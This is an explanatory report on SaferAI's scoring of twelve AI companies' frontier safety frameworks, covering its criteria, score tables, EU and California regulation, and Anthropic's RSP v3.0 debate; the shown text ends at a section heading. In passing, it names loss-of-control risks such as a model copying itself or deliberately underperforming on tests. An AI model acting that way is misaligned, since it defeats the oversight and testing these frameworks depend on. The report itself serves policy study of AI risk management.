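# SaferAI's Scoring of Twelve AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks

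## What was scored, and against what standard

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a paper scoring the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. A framework is a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most advanced AI. In the newest version of the paper, scores range from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

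SaferAI scored the companies' written frameworks against risk management practices in older dangerous industries, including nuclear power and aviation.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of the twelve companies wrote their frameworks to meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Four more companies signed later.

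AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks across its life, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and to explain how they will keep risk below those thresholds. If no safeguard can do that, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. Other paragraphs cover internal accountability and public transparency, with an exception for sensitive commercial information.

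The Seoul commitments are voluntary and loosely worded. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, including in the sentences on outside evaluations and on governments' part in setting thresholds. Companies may also base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or the safeguards in place, so a company can keep the Seoul promise with a list of dangerous capabilities. SaferAI's standard also requires a stated level of acceptable risk behind the list, and much of the companies' shortfall from a high score stems from that requirement. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

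By the end of 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42 (which had SaferAI's help in writing it), Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. SaferAI scored none of these eight, so Cohere's 8% is the lowest mark only among the twelve companies above.

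### What a framework contains

The documents go by different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and NVIDIA a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found nine recurring components in them. The central one is the capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a model nears such a threshold, the company promises better security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) and better safeguards against misuse.

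All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven address how to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. If testing misses some of those abilities, a company may believe its model is below a threshold when it is above it.

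A count like this shows whether a framework covers a topic, but not how firmly the company has committed itself. METR includes xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, yet xAI says it outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures it "may utilize". Discretionary language such as "may" or "as appropriate" leaves a company free not to act. A marginal-risk clause also weakens a commitment. It judges a company's risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible, so the company may accept more danger whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

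### The standard: one chain from harm to safeguard

SaferAI based its standard for a good framework on its own earlier work. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies had written their policies with little reference to the risk management literature and had departed from its norms without clear justification. They were most worried that no company said how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, they wrote, risk can keep rising as models improve while the safeguards become less adequate. Three of the six people who wrote the paper (Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray) later helped to score the companies. But most parts of the framework come from other industries: probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear plants, acceptable accident rates from aviation, and audit committees from listed companies.

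The procedure starts with identifying risks. Developers review those in the published literature, and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. They also look for risks nobody has listed through open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. In the next stage, risk modelling, developers write out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to real harm. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which run forward from an initial fault, and fault trees, which run backward from a failure to its possible causes. Breaking a scenario into steps lets experts estimate the probability of each one.

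Next the developer sets a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as the probability of a given severity of harm per unit of time, such as a year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they allow the developer to describe a scenario instead, as long as it sets a numerical limit on the scenario's probability. Their model is aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They think regulators should set the figure for AI too, and that companies should set their own only until regulators do.

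Engineers can't directly compare a test result with a yearly probability of disaster, so the developer translates the risk tolerance into thresholds on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high the risk is, such as a model's result on a test of dangerous capability. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests refused. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold, so that if the model reaches the first, its safeguards must reach the second. To link the KRI threshold to real-world risk, Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. For example, the experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points.

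Suppose a company accepts at most a 1% chance per year that criminals using its AI model cause $500 million of damage, a ceiling that Campos and colleagues also use in a fictional example. In its risk model, the company assumes that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year, that one in 25 successful break-ins causes that much damage, and that attackers do no harm if the safeguards stop them. Experts use the AI model's score on a test of hacking skill to estimate how often attackers using it break in.

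| Score on the hacking test (KRI) | Chance that an assisted attacker breaks in | Yearly chance of a $500 million loss without safeguards | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop (KCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | about 0.8% | none |
| 60% | 5% | about 4% | 75% |
| 80% | 10% | about 8% | 87.5% |

*All figures are invented.*

The third column multiplies 20 attempts by the chance of a break-in and by 1/25. At a score of 60%, the risk is about four times the limit, so the safeguards have to stop three attackers in four. If the company's best safeguards stop 80% of attackers, it can go ahead with the model that scores 60%. For the model that scores 80%, the same safeguards cut the risk from 8% to 1.6%, which is still over the limit. That model would have passed if the company had accepted a 2% risk. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguard strength) determine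 the third, so Campos and colleagues regard a capability threshold without a stated tolerance as incomplete.

After thresholds, the standard covers three kinds of safeguards. Containment measures secure a model's weights against theft and leaks. Deployment measures guard against misuse of a deployed model, for example by filtering its inputs and outputs. Assurance processes produce evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not itself cause harm. Campos and colleagues noted that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so they ask developers for a credible plan to build one.

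If the safeguards cannot reach the required threshold, the developer must pause development until they can. Campos and colleagues want most of the work finished before the final training run, so that the developer learns of any shortfall early, while commercial pressure to release is weaker. Testing continues through training and after release, because new tools and prompting methods can make a finished model more capable.

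Finally, the standard calls for people who can check and overrule decisions. A named manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the people who make risk decisions, but does not make those decisions. The board oversees senior management. Internal or external auditors, independent of the teams they examine, test whether the system works. Outside experts also vet the capability tests and run their own.

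Campos and colleagues admit that the middle of the chain is weak. Researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how AI would cause many of the harms, and current methods cannot rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below a set tolerance. The table above uses invented inputs. A real company could write down a tolerance and name a risk owner today, but it could not fill in the second column with much confidence. The scoring paper therefore describes its benchmark as aspirational.

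SaferAI turned the standard into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These divide into 65 criteria, each with its own checklist and weight. The team scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, then took weighted averages to get a score for each group of related criteria and for each dimension.

### Why the wording has legal force

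When the companies signed in Seoul, a broken promise cost them reputation at most. Two bodies of law have since changed that.

In the European Union, the route is the AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the duties for it underspecified. The usual standards process was too slow to specify them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that follows it can use it to show presumptive compliance with the Act. *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the first signatories.

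Signatories to the EU GPAI Code of Practice must have a written framework, and some of the requirements for it closely resemble the SaferAI standard. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The framework must also state who holds four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These correspond roughly to the board, the risk owner, the chief risk officer and the auditor described by Campos and colleagues.

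The EU's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

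California's Senate Bill 53 (SB-53) bears more directly on a framework's exact wording. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state can enforce "we will not deploy" much more easily than "we may consider a delay." Firm promises are therefore more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, and a cautious lawyer might well advise vagueness. SaferAI creates the opposite incentive by marking down discretionary language.

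SB-53 was still the model for American states in late 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks. On 18 November California released "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

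These approaching deadlines seem to have had some effect on the documents. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision authority, all of which Campos and colleagues had asked for in early 2025.

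### The study and its versions

SaferAI had rated AI companies twice before the paper, in October 2024 and July 2025. The 2024 rating covered everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For the paper, the team read only the frameworks because it considered only these to be formal commitments to ongoing practices.

Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos published the paper on 1 December 2025. Galizzi and Schaffelder joined them for a revision in March 2026, and a correction followed. Some figures changed, so a score quoted from the December version may not match the current one. Stelling and Campos also wrote a different paper in 2025 with Yang, Gipiškis, Staufer, Chin and others. That paper compares industry practice with the measures in the EU Code and does not score the twelve frameworks.

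The companies' documents have also changed. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The highest score in the study therefore belongs to a policy no longer in force. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The SaferAI team scored the older policy because they found it more comprehensive, so the text they scored may not be the text a regulator would enforce.

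## What the scores show

The newest version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the twelve companies the scores below. Each overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. The last row gives the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching the best score any of the twelve got on each criterion.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
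|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
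| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension. Anthropic ranks first, one point ahead of OpenAI, because of its governance score. On the average of the other three dimensions, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%. G42 is third but would be fifth without governance. xAI is above the median on identifying and analysing risks but last on treating them. Anthropic also came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which looks at far more than frameworks.

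### Risk identification

Most companies watch for two to four kinds of danger, usually from among cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people and loss of control over AI. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. OpenAI scores highest on known risks (63%), partly because it divides loss of control into separate problems, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming on tests.

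Companies rarely explain why they exclude certain risks. OpenAI and Meta list conditions a risk must meet before they track it (including that it be plausible, measurable and severe), but neither shows how the excluded risks fail to meet them. Cohere says it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. It scored 10% because the criterion requires scientific consensus, the company's own threat modelling or outside validation, and Cohere's reason provides none of these.

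The frameworks contain almost nothing on searching for risks that nobody has listed yet. Nine companies score 0% on this and none scores above 10%. Amazon and G42 get small marks for suggesting that red teaming might reveal something new, and NVIDIA for writing that it may test for "emerging risks". In an early version of its framework, OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and described a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the current version has no such workstream.

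Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) score highest on risk modelling because they publish threat scenarios. In one of Meta's, an AI model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and carries out a ransom attack or theft from start to finish. Meta also lists reliably solving hacking challenges at a professional's level as an ability that would make this possible. xAI breaks making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, an approach Stelling and colleagues consider the industry's leading practice.

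Neither company publishes a probability or severity for its scenarios, so an outsider can't tell which ones contribute most to the risk. By contrast, Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither connects its ratings to a worked-out scenario.

### Risk analysis and evaluation

Ten of the twelve companies score below 22% in this dimension. One reason is that no company states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, so all twelve score 0% on that criterion.

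SaferAI wants companies to state both how severe a harm is and how likely they will allow it to be, but OpenAI and xAI state only the severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would therefore cross xAI's threshold but probably not OpenAI's. Each company gets 50% for describing a tolerance in words, although xAI has none for loss of control. Without a probability, OpenAI's definition is consistent with accepting a one-in-ten yearly chance of severe harm or a one-in-a-million chance.

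Google DeepMind is even less specific and gets 10%. It links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. For models that might act against their developers' intentions, it declines to set any criteria for acceptable risk because it considers those thresholds exploratory. Meta scores highest (75%) for stating its risk tolerance in words. It lists outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from AI-run scams.

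The thresholds are also vague. Eight companies score 10% or below on numerical key risk indicators (KRIs), and many use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help counts as meaningful. One of the few measurable thresholds is OpenAI's for AI that improves itself, which is met when a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

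Companies give even fewer numbers for key control indicators (KCIs), which measure the safeguards. No company scores above 10% on numerical KCIs for deployment measures. A company could, for example, require that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model past its safeguards succeed. Without a figure like that, outsiders can't calculate how much of the risk the safeguards are supposed to remove. The top score is higher for numerical containment KCIs, which cover the security of model weights. Google DeepMind gets 50% there, and ties its thresholds to security levels from the research organisation RAND, which gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic gets 10%, and the other ten companies get zero.

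The last step in this dimension is a promise to stop if the safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the top score of 50%, but their promises differ. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" at its highest capability level. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", so the equal score looks generous to xAI. Meta commits to stopping only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment would not apply if a competitor's model could already do the same thing. Anthropic also has a marginal-risk clause, under which it might lower its safeguards if another company develops dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

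### Risk treatment

Amazon and xAI are at opposite ends of the scores for containment measures. Amazon, which scores 74%, spends nearly three pages on its security, names the encryption standards it uses and applies formal methods, a form of mathematical checking, to some of its systems. xAI, which says it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", scores 0%, as does Naver. Meta gets 75% for saying how secure a model should be at each level of danger, but 10% for describing the measures that would achieve this.

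Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the highest score for deployment measures (the safeguards against misuse), at only 40%. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" in some detail without committing to them, and Google DeepMind lists measures it "may include". Anthropic describes its current safeguards in detail but gives only broad aims for the next level.

The median score is 6% for assurance processes, which are meant to show that a dangerous model won't itself cause harm. SaferAI looks for a credible plan to develop them, evidence that they would be good enough, and a clear statement of the assumptions behind them. Companies mostly offer a goal or a research topic. OpenAI, which scored highest at 30%, describes properties it would like a safe model to have. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but doesn't explain how, and Google DeepMind writes that it is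 "actively researching approaches". Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty about an unsolved problem. Even so, a regulator could not tell from these documents whether a company would have these processes ready in time.

The companies score highest in this dimension on testing. Anthropic receives the only 100% among the study's 780 individual scores, for committing to repeat its evaluations both at fixed intervals and as computing power grows. Naver, eleventh overall, gets 90% for promising new tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

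All twelve companies score 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The criterion requires a company to let evaluators write their reports independently. A company could add this promise to its framework immediately, since it takes no new science. But improving its score gives it little reason to do so, because full marks on this criterion would add only about 0.2 percentage points to its overall result under SaferAI's weights.

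### Risk governance

Companies are fairly good at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They are much worse at describing who can challenge the decision.

Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and deployment and oversees the policy. No other company scores above 25% for an executive risk officer. Anthropic's role may not match the standard, because the standard keeps a chief risk officer out of such decisions. Anthropic also gets credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives the company's safety reports, and for promising to let staff report violations anonymously.

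OpenAI scores 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and the remaining risk and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can decide without it, but a board committee can review their decisions and the board can reverse them. G42 scores 90% for a management risk committee that includes its general counsel and its heads of responsible AI and technology risk. Each of these companies scores poorly on what the other two do well. Anthropic has no management risk committee, OpenAI has no executive risk officer, and G42 has no separate advisory committee, at least on paper.

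Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, score 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under its existing independent audit. It doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only paperwork. External audits are more common. G42 promises one every year and scores 90%. Anthropic promises one roughly every year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the auditor need not check whether the procedures work.

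### What the peer ceiling means

A company that copied the best provision for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore make much stronger commitments using provisions that already exist. The 54% score does not measure whether the commitments would work, and a provision that suits one company may not suit another.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that weak governance reflects a failure to adopt known practices, since banks, nuclear operators and airlines have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis, where the ceiling is just 39%, they suggest that mature methods may not exist yet. The same contrast appears within risk treatment, where companies can use conventional cybersecurity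 to protect a model's weights but have fewer established methods for preventing its misuse.

Recent research supports the second explanation up to a point. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which SaferAI staff helped to write, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and treated rigorous, quantitative risk modelling as a field with open questions. Missing methods can explain why companies do not prove that their safeguards keep risk below a limit, but not why they set no numerical limit. Google DeepMind is the only company to get any credit for seeking guidance on what risk to accept, and it gets 10%. Reluctance therefore also seems to explain part of the low score in risk analysis.

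Some of the best provisions come from companies that do not have the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the leading five. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside that group has the top score. Half of these criteria are in governance, where Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all fall below the median.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The study covers only the documents, so it can't show which explanation is right. Amazon's security section seems hard to dismiss as an easy promise, since it describes specific infrastructure. G42's plan for annual external audits is easier to doubt until an audit appears. G42 also holds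 or shares five of the 16 top scores, and SaferAI's help with its framework may account for some of them. Three of the 16 top scores are only 10%, on criteria where the leading five all scored zero.

### Two frameworks that lost commitments

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on the study. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft in August, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues compared the texts and lowered several scores.

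| Company and subject | Earlier text | Later text | Criteria that lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | Commits to external red-team tests of safeguards | "May" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications | Outside verification of deployment measures, outside replication of tests, external audit |
| xAI: law enforcement | Commits to notify "immediately" | "We may notify" | Escalation, information sharing |
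| Google DeepMind: monitoring after release | Names sources of evidence, such as misuse incidents and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of KCIs |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of KCIs |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | KRI thresholds, risk tolerance |
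| Google DeepMind: competitors | No provision | Allows it to consider risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment | Risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advisory committee |

The safety case in the fourth row is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had to revise that argument as its red teaming and threat models changed under the old wording, but now it first decides whether a revision is necessary.

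xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. It had released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, a month before the final framework, and the model's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4. But had the draft been in force, outsiders could have asked what xAI was doing about the result.

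Neither company published a clear justification for the weaker wording. They may have learned that the original commitments were badly designed, or simplified the text while keeping the same internal practices. Without a change log, an outsider can't tell either case from a retreat. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its unilateral commitment to pause.

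### Comparing SaferAI's editions

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings than in the first edition, in October 2024. SaferAI changed its method between the two editions, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the companies' risk management got worse.

The first edition covered six companies and graded them out of five. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, a news report from the time, the researchers looked at companies' red teaming and their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risk. Anthropic came first, and xAI got 0. By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring the published frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

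This change alone could lower a company's score. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, and the first edition took research papers into account. The framework that SaferAI scored for the current study does not include the practice, so Anthropic gets 0% for it. SaferAI could not tell whether the paper described a lasting practice or a one-off experiment.

Increases are also hard to interpret. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta's July 2025 score as 22%, up from 14% the year before. Meta published its first framework between the two editions, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the change of method makes it impossible to say how much.

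Scores since July 2025 are easier to compare, although small differences still mean little. Anthropic went from 35% in July to 34% in the current version of the study. The current score is based on a policy from May 2025, before the July ratings came out, so the lost point probably reflects SaferAI's rescoring rather than new wording in the policy. xAI fell from 18% to 16% after its August revision. Google DeepMind stayed at 20% despite losing points for version 3.0, so the deductions were either too small to change the rounded total or offset by gains elsewhere.

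## How companies responded, and how far the scores can be trusted

### What companies said

Google DeepMind appears to be the only company that has publicly answered SaferAI's ratings, in response to the July 2025 edition. A spokesperson told TIME that recent reports had not taken all of the company's safety efforts into account, and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured." The statement covered both SaferAI's ratings and a Future of Life Institute index released the same day, and did not dispute any particular score. Campos told TIME that Google scored low because it makes few solid commitments in its policies, though it does some good safety research. His explanation is compatible with the company's statement. He also called Google's release of the Gemini 2.5 model without safety information an "egregious failure."

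Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME. Campos had criticised the company for weakening its policy on insider threats days before it released its Claude 4 models. In its version history, Anthropic calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote. The footnote lists the thieves that the security standard for ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safeguard levels, does not have to stop. It previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but the revision excluded sophisticated insiders in general. SaferAI's current scores apply to this narrower version.

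No company seems to have responded publicly to the December 2025 paper or its 2026 revision. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* (2025) described what appear to be the paper's results but included no reply from a company. The American Bazaar reported statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI in December 2025, but they were responding to the Future of Life Institute's latest index. xAI's full statement was "Legacy media lies", which seemed to be an automated reply.

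### Anthropic's case for flexibility

Anthropic made the fullest public argument against the kind of commitment SaferAI rewards, though it was not replying to SaferAI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's marginal-risk clause had already weakened that commitment. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if a cautious company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious one can no longer do useful safety research.

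Anthropic now lists separately what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, for example, it promises to extend its existing protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry goes further and includes security at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by states and note that Anthropic no longer commits to it unilaterally.

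Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, makes a further argument in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, he writes, a model that reached the next thresholds for weapons or AI research would have needed security against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build that in time except by pausing, possibly for years. Anyone assessing a model therefore had a powerful reason to find it below the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic's judgments were unreasonable, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that conclusion.

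Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to act, because the evidence is likely to be ambiguous when the company has to decide. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk in question was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either, and fears that a company that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm. He would rather set targets that are ambitious but achievable.

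Anthropic's own records support his diagnosis. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Pressure can do the most harm when a judgment is subjective and its consequence is burdensome. A company can relieve that pressure by removing the consequence, as Anthropic did, or by letting someone with less at stake make the judgment, the option SaferAI's standard favours.

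In their revised paper, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. They answer that how flexible a framework should be depends on its purpose. Flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning how to manage risk, but not regulators, investors or the public, who need to know what a company will do and whether it has kept its word. Stelling and colleagues don't decide which purpose should prevail, but note that legislators increasingly assume frameworks are meant to serve these outside readers.

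Other critics focused on trust. In comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one reader argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, and that his writing had long discussed escape clauses. In the post, he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

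Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it won't follow. They also value the new roadmap of safety goals and the new Risk Reports, which cover the overall danger from Anthropic's models and come out every three to six months. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

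Karnofsky has a good case against promising a pause that depends on safeguards nobody knows how to build, but it applies to only a small part of what SaferAI scores. Setting up an internal audit, naming a risk owner or letting outside evaluators publish freely doesn't give a company's staff a reason to underrate a model, and most companies score badly on these measures too.

### Promises and practice

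Google DeepMind complained that the ratings miss much of what it does. That complaint applies more strongly to the paper than to the first edition, because SaferAI now reads only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues concede that this can produce too low a score for a company with strong internal practices but a thin framework, and too high a score for one that writes a good framework but doesn't follow it.

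xAI provides an example of poor follow-through. It released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results. Anthropic has admitted to smaller lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that the risk was minimal. Since it was reporting on itself, outsiders learned only of the lapses it had found and chosen to publish.

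Some evidence also suggests that a written commitment changes what a company does. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with weapons without something very like the policy. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. His account is specific, though he is describing his own employer. He is less sure that the goal deserved all that effort, and he worries that the policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

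SaferAI defends its scores by saying that it chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That seems right, and it makes the low scores easier to interpret than the high ones. Outsiders can't hold a company to an internal audit that its framework doesn't promise, even if the company carries one out. When a framework does promise an audit, they still have to find out whether it takes place.

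### A commitment can be present and poor

Stelling and colleagues also concede that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. A company could define clear capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. To detect either problem, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

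OpenAI and Naver both score 90% for board oversight. OpenAI gets its score for its board's powers to review and reverse decisions, while Naver gets its score for writing that the board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decisions. Naver's sentence does assign the authority, which is what the criterion covers, but the equal scores don't show that oversight is equally good at the two companies.

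SaferAI's scale makes it easy to mistake a score for a rating of what a company actually does. For a score of 90%, a company's implementation should appear "complete, robust, and mature", but the scorers had only the company's description of it.

### Whether nuclear and aviation standards fit AI

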